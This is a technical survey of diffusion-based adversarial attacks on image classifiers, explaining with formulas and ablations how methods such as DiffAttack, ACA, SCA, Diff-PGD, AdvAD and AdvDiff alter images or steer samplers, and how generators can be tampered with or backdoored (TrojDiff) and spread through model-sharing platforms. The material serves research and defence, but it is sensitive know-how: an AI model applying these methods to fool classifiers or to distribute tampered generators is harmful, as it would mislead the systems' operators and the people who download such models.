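# Diffusion-based adversarial attacks: altering a given image versus building the attack into the image generator

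## What are the two families of diffusion-based attack?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog". An adversarial example is an image that the classifier labels wrongly although a person would label it correctly. Since 2023, researchers have been making adversarial examples in two ways with diffusion models, the kind of network behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. One way is to alter an existing photograph of a dog by running it through a diffusion model, so that it still looks like the same dog but the classifier labels it "cat". The other is to alter the generator itself and put it online, so that people who download it and ask for dogs get images that look fine to them but that the classifier labels wrongly.

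An image-specific attack computes an adversarial version of one given image. The attacker decides exactly which picture will fool the classifier, but has to repeat the work for each new picture. An embedded method alters the image generator instead, putting the adversarial behaviour in its weights, in its sampler (the step-by-step procedure that turns random noise into an image) or behind a trigger, a pattern that switches hidden behaviour on. The attacker does this work only once, but cannot control what people make with the generator after it is distributed.

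### The pixel attacks

Adversarial examples are older than diffusion models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), still about the simplest way to make one. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights so that its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, goes down. FGSM leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels so that the loss goes up:

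x_adv = x + b · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights, L the loss and b the most that any pixel may change. The gradient ∇ₓ L shows which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by b in that direction. With b = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the day, labelled an ordinary photograph. On handwritten digits, with b at a quarter of the range from black to white, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. They attribute this to classifiers behaving more linearly than people had assumed. If an image has n pixels and the weights on them have average size m, the changes add up to a shift of b · m · n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than b.

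In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step version of FGSM. PGD repeatedly takes a small FGSM step and pulls the result back inside a set of allowed changes, usually defined by a cap on the distance from the original image (a norm bound). When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at very similar losses, so they treat PGD as roughly the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

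All of this presumes a white-box attacker. *NADD* (2026), a paper on defences, describes PGD as assuming an attacker who can observe everything about the classifier and its defender. A black-box attacker cannot look inside the target, and commonly works with a surrogate, a different classifier whose gradients are available. The attacker hopes that images which fool the surrogate will also fool the target, and transferability is how often they do. Attacks are less effective without access to the target. A network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by training it on PGD examples kept an accuracy of 46% against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

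Researchers looked for alternatives to pixel noise partly because it transfers poorly. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who present a recent image-specific attack in *IDATA*, say the early pixel methods overfit to the surrogate's decision boundaries and cope badly with common preprocessing. Another reason is purification, a defence that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) sorts defences into better architectures, adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and purification. The advantage of purification is that it should work with any classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, call DiffPure the canonical version for images. It adds some noise to the input and then denoises it with a diffusion model, which pulls the picture back towards what natural images look like. Pixel noise that no camera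 would produce tends not to survive this process. Beerens and Higham (2025), in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, likewise note that pixel attacks often push an image outside the distribution of natural images, which makes it easier to purify.

The norm bound is also a poor proxy for whether a person would notice a change. Slightly warmer light in a photograph of a dog changes nearly every pixel by far more than any usual bound allows, yet nobody would relabel the photograph. Mądry and colleagues already listed better notions of perceptual similarity as future work. Unrestricted adversarial examples drop the bound, so something else has to keep the picture looking natural. Early attempts used hand-designed colour changes, which Pan and colleagues consider too limited. A diffusion model is a better candidate because it has learned from a great many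 natural images what such images look like. But without the bound, nothing guarantees by construction that a person would still give the image its old label, so somebody has to check.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set up the version on which the attacks build. Take a clean image x₀ and mix it with random Gaussian noise ε, in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

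xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. Ho and colleagues use 1,000 steps. On their schedule, the image has a weight of 0.95 at step 100 and the noise has a weight of 0.32. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and by step 1,000 the image's weight is below 0.01. Pan and colleagues report that image-specific methods often intervene about a tenth of the way through. At that point, the dog is still clearly visible.

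A neural network, written ε_θ, takes the noisy image xₜ and the step number and predicts the noise. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖² over random images, steps and noise, without using labels or a classifier. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

The sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds some fresh random noise after each step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network works without this, and their sampler, DDIM, turns up in most of the attacks. A DDIM step first uses the predicted noise to estimate the finished image:

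x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

It then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise, in the proportion that belongs to the next, less noisy step:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)

DDIM can skip steps, so 20 to 100 steps give about the same quality as 1,000. The intermediate estimate x̂₀ resembles a finished image, which is useful because an attacker can run a classifier on it during sampling.

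DDIM sampling adds no randomness after the initial noise. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) notes that the initial latent therefore uniquely determines the generated image. (A latent is the intermediate representation on which the model works, here the noisy xₜ.) Because sampling is deterministic, it can also be run backwards. DDIM inversion starts from a real photograph and steps towards noise to find the latent from which ordinary sampling would reproduce that photograph. The result is only approximate, because each backward step has to use the noise prediction from the less noisy end of the step, whereas sampling uses the one from the noisier end. The error shrinks as the steps get finer. Song and colleagues inverted and rebuilt CIFAR-10 images and measured a mean squared error of 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000,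 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Taking square roots, a typical pixel is off by about 12% of the full range at 10 steps and about 1% at 1,000. An attack that inverts a photograph in very few steps therefore degrades it somewhat before making any deliberate change.

SDEdit, an image-editing method from 2021, is a cruder way to bring a given image into the diffusion process. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image with the forward formula and then denoises the result, which keeps the layout and redraws the detail. Attacks use the same operation as a component, and diffusion-based purification uses it to defend against them.

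Stable Diffusion carries out all these steps in a compressed space. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, in which one network shrinks an image and another restores it. They then ran the diffusion on the shrunken version to save computation. Extra layers let a text prompt steer the result. In this type of model, a "latent" is a compressed representation that is also partly noisy during sampling.

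The last ingredient is guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, wanted images that belong more recognisably to a chosen class y, so they trained a classifier on noisy images and let its gradient correct the noise prediction at each step:

ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The factor s sets the strength of the guidance. Each step now moves the image slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident of y. This resembles FGSM, and Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, noted that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. They wondered whether this is why guided models score well on classifier-based quality measures. Dhariwal and Nichol had reported that they could raise the strength tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples, but their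 classifier was trained to handle noise and the label matched the image already being generated. Adversarial guidance adds a classifier's gradient to each sampling step in the same way, but does so to make the finished image get the wrong label.

Ho and Salimans then removed the classifier. Their method runs the network with and without the class or prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The formula contains no classifier gradient, so there is no longer a reason to suspect a hidden attack. Beerens and Higham's CRAFTed-Diffusion uses this classifier-free form to generate images, so any classifier gradient in an attack of that kind must enter through the network's weights.

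### Where Beerens and Higham drew the line

By April 2025, Beerens and Higham, mathematicians at the University of Edinburgh, had sorted diffusion-based attacks into two categories. The first covers techniques that attack specific images, and the second covers approaches that hide adversarial behaviour in the diffusion model.

Attacks that alter a given image commonly map a clean image into the latent space by DDIM inversion or SDEdit, perturb either the image or the latent, and then denoise. Wang and colleagues (2023) optimise the latent or the model's weights for a single image. DiffAttack, by Chen and colleagues, also steers the model's attention layers. Content-Based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA, 2023), from a different group led by another Chen, optimises latents after inversion without a norm bound. Xue and colleagues (2023) run PGD in the latent space and pass each result through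 an SDEdit-style clean-up before classification. Gao and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to video, and SCA (2024) uses captions to preserve an image's content during inversion.

Two further entries on this side fit less well. Guo and colleagues attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, rather than classifiers. Beerens and Higham describe Mist, by Liang and Wu (2023), as a way of deceiving classifiers, but its full title includes the phrase "improved adversarial examples for diffusion models". Such examples attack the diffusion model itself, so Mist probably belongs on neither side.

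Beerens and Higham class several methods as embedded attacks. AdvDiff, by Dai and colleagues, adds adversarial gradients during denoising, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat the same idea probabilistically. A follow-up by Dai's group is designed for attackers who have neither a ready-made classifier nor a dataset. VENOM (2025) combines a text prompt with adversarial guidance, while TrojDiff (2023) plants a backdoor that is triggered by a pattern in the starting noise. Deceptive Diffusion (2024), which Beerens and Higham wrote earlier with Catherine Higham, trains a generator on data that includes attacked images. CRAFTed-Diffusion also belongs to this family and achieves a similar result by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion.

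The methods in the second list are alike mainly in that none needs a photograph to start from. They use three separate mechanisms. In AdvDiff, VENOM and related methods, the attacker steers the sampler by interfering with each denoising step. This can leave the network unchanged, so "embedded" is a slightly loose description, and later authors have classified AdvDiff differently. Deceptive Diffusion and CRAFTed-Diffusion use trigger-free tampering, which changes the weights so that the ordinary sampler produces adversarial images for anyone who runs it. TrojDiff also changes the weights, but it installs a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

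A backdoor in an image generator produces adversarial examples only if the attacker designs it to. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe a backdoored diffusion model as one that, when given the trigger, consistently produces a result the attacker chose. That result may be a particular picture that every classifier labels correctly.

Other authors classify these attacks differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed sort eighteen attacks on image classifiers, face-recognition systems and object detectors by how they use the diffusion model: to optimise a latent, guide the sampler, produce physical patches, or get past purification. Their scheme groups Xue and colleagues' PGD method with AdvDiff because both act during denoising, whereas Beerens and Higham put them in different families. TrojDiff is not among the eighteen. Pan and colleagues treat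 VENOM as the same kind of attack as DiffAttack and ACA, and compare it with them in tests. Sorting by mechanism is useful for designing an attack, but what the attacker alters and what the defended system receives matter more to a defender, so the two families, with the second split by mechanism, suit a defender better.

| Method | What the attacker controls | What the victim receives | Which classifier gets the image wrong | Trigger needed? |
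|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific attack | One existing image and a private copy of a diffusion model | A finished image | The surrogate, and others if the image transfers | No |
| Steered sampler | The denoising steps | A finished image | The one whose gradient steers the sampler, and others if the image transfers | No |
| Trigger-free tampering | The training data or the weights | A generator, or images from it | The one that the attacker used in preparing the data or weights, and others if the images transfer | No |
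| Triggered backdoor | The training process, and often the trigger at the time of use | A generator that behaves normally without the trigger | Depends on the output the attacker chose; possibly none | Yes |

The third column shows why tampered generators are a concern. An attacker who steers the sampler still has to run the generator and deliver the images, but with tampered weights the victim does both. Truong and colleagues describe open platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a trained model, as an easy way to spread manipulated ones. Few users could train a replacement from scratch, so they use published models.

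### Measuring success and damage

Attack success rate is the share of attempted adversarial images that the classifier gets wrong. This is easy to interpret for an image-specific attack, because the result can be compared with the original photograph. An embedded method has no original, so the "correct" label is the requested class, which generators do not always draw recognisably. Beerens and Higham found that Inception-v3, a standard classifier, recognised only 42% of the cassette players and 62% of the gas pumps that an untampered Stable Diffusion v2 produced. An error rate of 58% on cassette players would therefore not be evidence of an attack. Success rates for embedded methods mean little without the clean generator's error rate for comparison, and some of those errors may be bad drawings that a person would reject too.

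The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which runs two sets of images through Inception-v3 and measures how far apart the resulting features are. A lower score means the two sets are more similar. Dhariwal and Nichol use FID as their main measure but warn that such metrics are an imperfect proxy for human judgement. FID also depends on the reference set. Dhariwal and Nichol compared their images with the whole training set, while Beerens and Higham compared a tampered model's images with the clean model's, so the two papers' scores cannot be compared directly. The classifier that Beerens and Higham attacked was also an Inception-v3. A successful attack shifts the features of the type of network that FID relies on, so the score may well get worse without any change that a person could see.

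## How is one given image turned into an adversarial one?

Image-specific attacks differ in how much noise they mix into the photograph, which quantity they adjust and how they find the direction of the adjustment. The one worth examining closely is DiffAttack, which Chen, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023). Their 2025 journal version reports ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time.

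### DiffAttack

DiffAttack runs Stable Diffusion with 20 DDIM steps and inverts the given image, such as a photograph of a dog, through only 5 of them. This produces a partly noisy latent xₜ, and denoising it through the same five steps gives back roughly the same dog. Because inversion is only approximate, Chen and colleagues also tune the empty prompt's embedding until the reconstruction is close to the photograph.

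After that, only the latent changes. In each of 30 rounds, the attacker denoises it, runs the resulting picture through the surrogate and adjusts the latent to lower a loss with three parts:

L = 10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure

L_attack is the negative of the surrogate classifier's loss on the true label, so lowering it raises that loss, as in FGSM. The multipliers are a poor guide to the importance of the three terms, because the terms differ greatly in size before weighting.

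L_transfer is aimed at the diffusion model itself. Stable Diffusion connects the prompt to the picture through cross-attention layers, which compute how strongly each location in the picture matches each word:

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d)

Q holds a vector for every location, K holds one for every word, and d is the length of these vectors. With the prompt "dog", the resulting map is bright over the dog and dim over the grass. DiffAttack averages the maps over the denoising steps and minimises the variance of the averaged map across the picture, so that the dog stands out no more than the grass does. The reasoning is that a model which can locate a dog from the word "dog" is in effect a second recogniser, so a picture that fools both it and the surrogate should be more likely to fool other classifiers. The prompt is the name of the category, which can be taken from the surrogate's own prediction,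 so the attacker does not need the true label.

L_structure preserves the image's layout. Self-attention layers compare locations within the image, and their maps show outlines and repeated shapes. The attacker keeps an unaltered copy of the inverted latent and penalises the squared difference between the copy's self-attention maps and those of the altered latent. The dog's fur may change, but its outline should stay roughly where it was.

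There is no limit on how much a pixel can change. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the largest change is 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, about thirteen times the largest change in the pixel attacks shown beside it. They describe the altered image as almost indistinguishable from the original.

### A one-pixel example

Denoising stands between the change to the latent and the finished picture, and it does not pass the change on intact. Suppose the picture is a single pixel with value 1.0, the predicted noise is 0.5 and ᾱ is 0.64 at the current step. The image then has a weight of √0.64 = 0.8 and the noise a weight of √0.36 = 0.6, so the latent is

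0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1

The DDIM estimate of the finished image recovers the pixel: (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.0.

The attacker raises the latent by 0.08, to 1.18. If the noise prediction stays at 0.5, the pixel becomes (1.18 − 0.30) / 0.8 = 1.10. But the prediction depends on the latent, so it will usually change too. If it rises by 0.04, to 0.54, the pixel becomes (1.18 − 0.324) / 0.8 = 1.07. The network has treated part of the attacker's increase as noise, and subtracting it removes three tenths of the change to the pixel. A rise of about 0.13 in the prediction would cancel the change.

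Such attacks produce smooth, picture-like changes because anything that resembles noise tends to disappear as the image is generated, while changes that the model treats as part of the scene survive. This filtering also makes the surrogate harder to fool. When Chen and colleagues removed the diffusion model from DiffAttack and perturbed the pixels directly, the accuracy of the surrogate, Inception-v3, fell to 0%. With the diffusion model in place but without L_transfer, it fell only to 10.9%.

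The prediction can also move the other way. If it had dropped by 0.04, the pixel would have ended at 1.13, further out than the attacker had pushed it. Such deviations can build up over many steps. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* that slight noise on a fully inverted latent, especially adversarial noise, can make the generated picture stop resembling the original.

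### What each part of DiffAttack contributes

For most of the ablations, Chen and colleagues made adversarial images with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and measured the average accuracy of ten other classifiers. Accuracy averages about 89% on unaltered images. It falls to 70.0% under the attack without a prompt or L_transfer, to 66.5% with the category name as a prompt, and to 65.4% with L_transfer added as well. L_transfer, which flattens the cross-attention and is the most distinctive idea in the method, therefore lowers the other classifiers' accuracy by about one point. It also makes the attack slightly worse on the surrogate, whose accuracy rises from 10.9% to 13.9%. A one-point difference, measured with one surrogate and 1,000 images, is weak evidence that the term matters much.

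The diffusion model itself contributes more to the attack. The pixel version, which could change each value by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels, left the other classifiers with 74.5% accuracy, eight points higher than the diffusion version without L_transfer did.

Chen and colleagues also tried changing the prompt instead of the latent, as ordinary image editors do. They started from the surrogate's second most likely category and optimised the text embedding. This fooled Inception-v3 about as well as changing the latent (13.4% accuracy against 13.9%), but the other classifiers' accuracy stayed at 80.1%. Chen and colleagues think text gives too little control over local areas of the picture.

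How closely the result resembles the original depends mostly on how far the attacker inverts the image. The more noise in the latent, the more of the picture the denoiser has to redraw, and the more room the attack has to change it. With 10 inversion steps and no other safeguards, the FID was 97.9, against 57.8 for unaltered images. Cutting the inversion to 5 steps lowered it to 66.7. Holding the self-attention maps in place lowered it to 63.5, and tuning the empty prompt lowered it to 62.3. LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look (0 means identical), fell from 0.372 to 0.142 with the shorter inversion and then to 0.126 with the other two safeguards.

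Keeping the adversarial image close to the original makes DiffAttack less effective. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the full method reduced other classifiers' average accuracy to 38.2%. Removing the structure controls reduced it further, to 25.5%, but raised LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, from 0.150 to 0.279. DiffAttack's success rate therefore depends on how much the image is allowed to change, and is hard to interpret without a measure of that change.

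### ACA and the memory problem

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) inverts the photograph much further. Its method, ACA, runs all 50 DDIM steps to reach almost pure noise and makes its change there. A captioning model writes the prompt. ACA denoises with a guidance scale of 7.5, compared with 2.5 in DiffAttack. Stronger guidance magnifies small inversion errors, so ACA tunes the empty-prompt embedding separately at every step. Inverting and reconstructing images without an attack raises the average error rate of ten classifiers only from 6.8% to 7.4%.

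The attack searches for a perturbation δ of the noise latent that raises the surrogate's loss, with a small penalty for squared distance from the original. No element of δ may exceed 0.1. ACA therefore does have a norm bound, but it applies to the noise, where a small change can alter the finished picture's colour, texture and shape together. In one example, the attack recoloured the sky and changed the pattern of a hot-air balloon. Sometimes the main subject changes too, and Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues suspect that poor image captions are the cause.

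To improve δ, the attacker has to know how the finished picture responds to it. By the chain rule, that response is the product of the derivatives of all 50 denoising steps:

∂z₀/∂z_T = ∂z₀/∂z₁ · ∂z₁/∂z₂ · … · ∂z_{T−1}/∂z_T

Each factor corresponds to a full pass through a large network, and an ordinary gradient calculation keeps the intermediate results of every pass in memory until it has worked back through them. Memory runs out with 50 passes, but DiffAttack has only five.

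ACA replaces the whole product with a constant, which Chen and colleagues call the skip gradient. They rearrange the forward formula into z₀ = zₜ/√ᾱₜ minus a noise term, treat the noise as fixed and get a derivative of 1/√ᾱₜ. In the one-pixel example, fixing the noise would give 1/0.8 = 1.25, while the actual response, with the predicted noise changing with the input, was 0.07/0.08, or about 0.88. At the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion, the constant reaches about 14.6.

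Any positive constant leads to the same update, because ACA normalises its gradient and then uses only the sign of each element. The skip gradient mainly loses accuracy in its direction, because it ignores how changing one of the latent's thousands of values alters the noise prediction for many others. It moves each element of the noisy latent as though it were the same element of the finished one. ACA still works, perhaps because it takes ten rounds and carries momentum, a running sum of earlier gradients, from one to the next. In its ablation, momentum made the images fool other classifiers considerably more often, and a function that gently keeps pixel values within the valid range added a small further improvement.

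### SCA: a more exact inversion

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, trace much of the drift in ACA's pictures to its approximate inversion. DDIM inversion looks for one noisy latent that leads back to the photograph. SCA records a whole series of noise terms instead. It mixes the photograph with fresh, independent noise at every level, which gives a set of latents xₜ, and then works out what random term the sampler would have had to add to get from each latent to the next:

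zₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − μ̂ₜ) / σₜ

Here μ̂ₜ is the sampler's prediction for the next latent and σₜ is the amount of fresh noise added at that step. Replaying the sampler with these recorded terms reproduces the photograph by construction, even with only 10 to 20 steps. The attack then changes the starting latent but not the recorded terms, which hold much of the photograph's detail and so help keep the result close to it.

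SCA uses the same perturbation cap, step size and number of rounds as ACA. It leaves out the penalty on squared distance, which Zihao Pan and colleagues think does little to preserve what a picture shows.

SCA also replaces the skip gradient. It nudges the latent in several random directions, denoises each version and records how the finished picture changes. It then weights each direction by how much the resulting change would raise the surrogate's loss, and averages the weighted directions. In the one-pixel example, SCA would apply the push of 0.08 and measure the resulting change of 0.07. No gradient has to pass back through the denoiser, so memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, but every trial requires a full denoising run. In an ablation over five classifiers, including the surrogate, the average success rate was 63.2% with this estimate, 30.7% with the skip gradient and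 6.6% for unaltered images. The ablation is weaker evidence about ACA, because SCA takes fewer and larger steps with a different sampler, which makes it a poor fit for a fixed-noise assumption. ACA uses the skip gradient and still makes more than half of the unseen classifiers' predictions wrong.

The caption also affects the result. SCA uses a large multimodal model to write several sentences about the image. When Pan and colleagues replaced it with a model that writes one short line, their example picture of a coffee cup changed much more. With no caption, the picture hardly changed and the attack failed. They attribute this failure to overly strong constraints, which is odd given that they had just removed the text.

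### Diff-PGD: a denoiser inside a pixel attack

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, leave the perturbation on the pixels. Their method, Diff-PGD, is ordinary PGD with one addition. In each round it makes a cleaned copy of the current image with SDEdit, adding noise and denoising for K steps, and classifies the copy:

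x ← P[ x + η · sign(∇ₓ L(f(SDEdit(x, K)), y)) ]

Here f is the classifier, η is the step size, and P is the operation that pulls the image back within the pixel bound, which is 16/255 in the main test. The attack computes the loss after SDEdit has purified the image, so pixel noise that SDEdit would remove does not raise the loss, and the attack's updates do not favor it.

The procedure produces two slightly different images that both fool the classifier. The perturbed image x stays within the pixel bound but looks noisier, while its cleaned copy looks more natural. Haotian Xue and colleagues treat them as alternatives for different purposes.

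Memory limits K, since the gradient has to pass back through every SDEdit step. A K of 10% to 30% of the full schedule worked well. To fit this in memory, they shorten the schedule, so that 100 steps out of 1,000 become 4 out of 40. They also replaced the derivative of the whole SDEdit pass with a constant, much as ACA does, which cut memory use to a quarter while keeping the success rate high.

Earlier methods for stylised attacks added up losses for style, smoothness and misclassification, and had to balance them against one another. Diff-PGD avoids this by leaving realism to SDEdit, so it can take an image that already has the desired style and make it adversarial in a separate step. One variant changes only a masked region, and another produces patches to print. In one demonstration, a patch made from a picture of a cat led a classifier to label a backpack as a Yorkshire terrier. The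 demonstrations are individual photographs, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds.

### Doing without the trained denoiser

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, keep the DDIM formulas and drop the diffusion network. They draw one random noise image and use it in place of the noise prediction at every step. With the noise fixed, sampling leads exactly back to the photograph. The attack then shifts the noise slightly at each step, using the gradient of the attacked classifier and a cap on the size of the shift. If δₜ is the shift at step t, the result works out as

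x_adv = x + Σ λₜ · δₜ, where λₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ)/√ᾱₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁)/√ᾱₜ₋₁

The adversarial image is thus the original plus a weighted sum of terms derived from classifier gradients, and the caps keep the total within an ordinary pixel bound of 8/255. In this form, AdvAD closely resembles a pixel attack with an unusual schedule of step sizes, which shrink as sampling goes on. The gradient shrinks too, because AdvAD follows log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, and this function flattens out as p approaches zero. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss, stays large after the classifier is already wrong.

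The changes can be very small. With full access to ResNet-50 and 1,000 steps, AdvAD succeeded on 99.7% of images, with an average Euclidean distance of 1.06 from the original. PGD succeeded on 98.6%, with a distance of 8.17. With only 10 steps, AdvAD's distance rose to 7.21, which suggests that the small distance comes from taking many fine steps. The smaller changes also fooled other classifiers less often. An extreme version, AdvAD-X, stops adding shifts wherever the classifier is already wrong. Its changes are so slight that rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would erase many of them. Li and colleagues therefore tested it on unrounded values, which someone submitting a normal image file could not use.

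AdvAD has no model of what pictures look like, so its images seem natural only because they barely differ from the originals. DiffAttack and ACA make far larger changes and depend on the diffusion model to keep the images plausible.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without the diffusion process. The attacker encodes the photograph, adjusts the compressed code to fool a surrogate model, and decodes the result. During the adjustment, the attacker applies random image transformations and occasionally smooths the code. The gradient passes through a single decoder, so the attack doesn't have to hold a long chain of denoising steps in memory. However, without a denoiser to correct a bad perturbation, the attack relies on the decoder alone to keep the picture natural.

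### Changing the weights for one image

Some attacks also alter the diffusion model's weights, so at first sight they resemble embedded methods. An early example is Wang and colleagues' 2023 method, which Chen and colleagues describe as combining a semantic transformation with a mask on the latent.

The preference-alignment method of Jiang and colleagues, APA, changes weights to preserve likeness. They argue that when an attacker optimises for likeness and misclassification at once, the optimiser takes a shortcut and ruins the picture to fool the classifier. So APA separates the two. It first trains a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the network, on the given photograph alone. The training objective is the ordinary denoising loss, with no classifier involved:

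minimise ‖ε − ε_{θ+Δθ}(zₜ, t, c)‖² over Δθ

Here Δθ is the LoRA and c is the prompt. After fine-tuning on this one photograph, the network reproduces it even from a disturbed latent. APA then attacks by optimising the inverted latent, or optionally the prompt embedding, against a surrogate. For the gradient, it uses either ACA's constant or gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest, so that the exact gradient fits in memory but takes more computation.

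During the last denoising steps, APA also applies adversarial guidance. An unfinished latent decodes to a blurry picture that could mislead the surrogate, so APA blends an estimate of the finished latent with the original photograph's latent, weighting the original in proportion to the noise. At the noise weight of 0.6 from the one-pixel example, the surrogate would receive a picture decoded from a blend of 60% original latent and 40% estimated latent. The LoRA contains no attack and, without the later steps, only makes the model better at redrawing one photograph.

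Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, put the attack into the model's weights. They argue that an ordinary diffusion model has learned what natural images look like, but adversarial images need features that are rare in natural ones, so the model should shift towards adversarial ones. For each photograph, TRAIL adds noise, denoises and updates the weights of the denoising network to lower a weighted sum of two losses, one rewarding misclassification by the surrogate and the other penalising distance from the photograph. To save memory, the update passes the gradient back through a single prediction step. TRAIL then noises the photograph again and denoises it with the updated network, guided by the same two losses.

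The amount of noise again controls the trade-off. Yuhao Xue and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far the denoised latent can end up from the original, and the bound grows with the noise level. This gives a formula for the compromise that DiffAttack makes with its inversion depth.

TRAIL comes closest to trigger-free tampering, because its altered weights make the model more likely to produce adversarial images. But the loss covers only the given image, so training does not reward the network for making other images adversarial, and the attacker has to adapt it again for the next one. The victim receives a finished image and never runs the altered model. By that criterion, TRAIL and APA are both image-specific.

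| Method | What the attacker optimises | Diffusion weights changed? | How the gradient gets through denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | The latent after 5 of 20 inversion steps | No | Through all five steps |
| ACA | The latent after all 50 inversion steps | No | Replaced by a constant |
| Diff-PGD | The pixels | No | Through a short SDEdit pass, or replaced by a constant |
| SCA | The starting latent, with recorded noise fixed | No | Estimated from random trials |
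| AdvAD | The noise used at each step | No diffusion network | No network to pass through |
| APA | A LoRA for likeness, then the latent or the prompt | Yes, without an attack objective | Replaced by a constant, or exact with checkpointing |
| TRAIL | The denoising network, then the guided sampling | Yes, with an attack objective | Through one prediction step |

### When the attacker sees only labels

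All of these methods take gradients from a classifier, either the target or a surrogate. In the hard-label setting, the attacker submits a picture and gets back only a label, with no gradient or confidence score. SCA's random trials do not solve this problem as they stand, because they still use the surrogate's gradient to judge which changes to the picture are useful. The attacker also cannot rely on comparing labels before and after a tiny change, because nearly every such change leaves the label the same.

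Labels become informative near the boundary between two classes. Suppose the label in the one-pixel example is correct when the latent is 1.10 and wrong when it is 1.18. By submitting the picture made from 1.14, the attacker learns which half of the interval contains the point where the label changes, and every further query halves the interval again. With a real latent, the attacker also has to search for a direction in which the boundary is close, so that the picture changes as little as possible. Each attempt requires a denoising run and a query to the target, whose owner can count the queries.

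## How can a sampler be steered to produce adversarial images from noise?

An image-specific attack needs an existing picture to start from. An attacker who only needs some picture of a dog that the classifier labels "cat" can instead start from random noise and push the sampler slightly at each denoising step. This changes the rule for getting from one latent to the next but leaves the trained network unchanged.

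### AdvDiff's guidance rule

The rule that most later methods build on comes from *AdvDiff*, by Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), which appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. Suppose the true class y is "dog". In ordinary sampling, each step draws the next latent from a bell curve whose centre μ comes from the diffusion network:

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ, y) + σₜ · z

Here z is fresh random noise, and σₜ sets how much of it the sampler adds. The attacker wants latents that are likely under this bell curve and also lead the classifier to a wrong label y_a, here "cat". By Bayes' rule, the distribution of such latents is proportional to a product:

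p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, y, y_a) ∝ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, y) · p_f(y_a | xₜ₋₁)

The first factor is the bell curve. The second is the probability that the attacked classifier f gives to "cat", which has no simple formula, so Dai and colleagues approximate its logarithm by a straight line near μ, with slope g = ∇ log p_f(y_a | μ). The logarithm of the bell curve is −(xₜ₋₁ − μ)²/2σₜ², up to a constant. Adding the two and completing the square gives

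−(xₜ₋₁ − μ)²/2σₜ² + g · (xₜ₋₁ − μ) = −(xₜ₋₁ − μ − σₜ²g)²/2σₜ² + constant

This is the same bell curve with its centre moved by σₜ²g, so the attacker can draw a latent in the ordinary way and then shift it. Dai and colleagues add a strength factor s. Because xₜ₋₁ should lie close to μ, they compute the gradient at the latent they have just drawn:

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + s · σₜ² · ∇ log p_f(y_a | xₜ₋₁)

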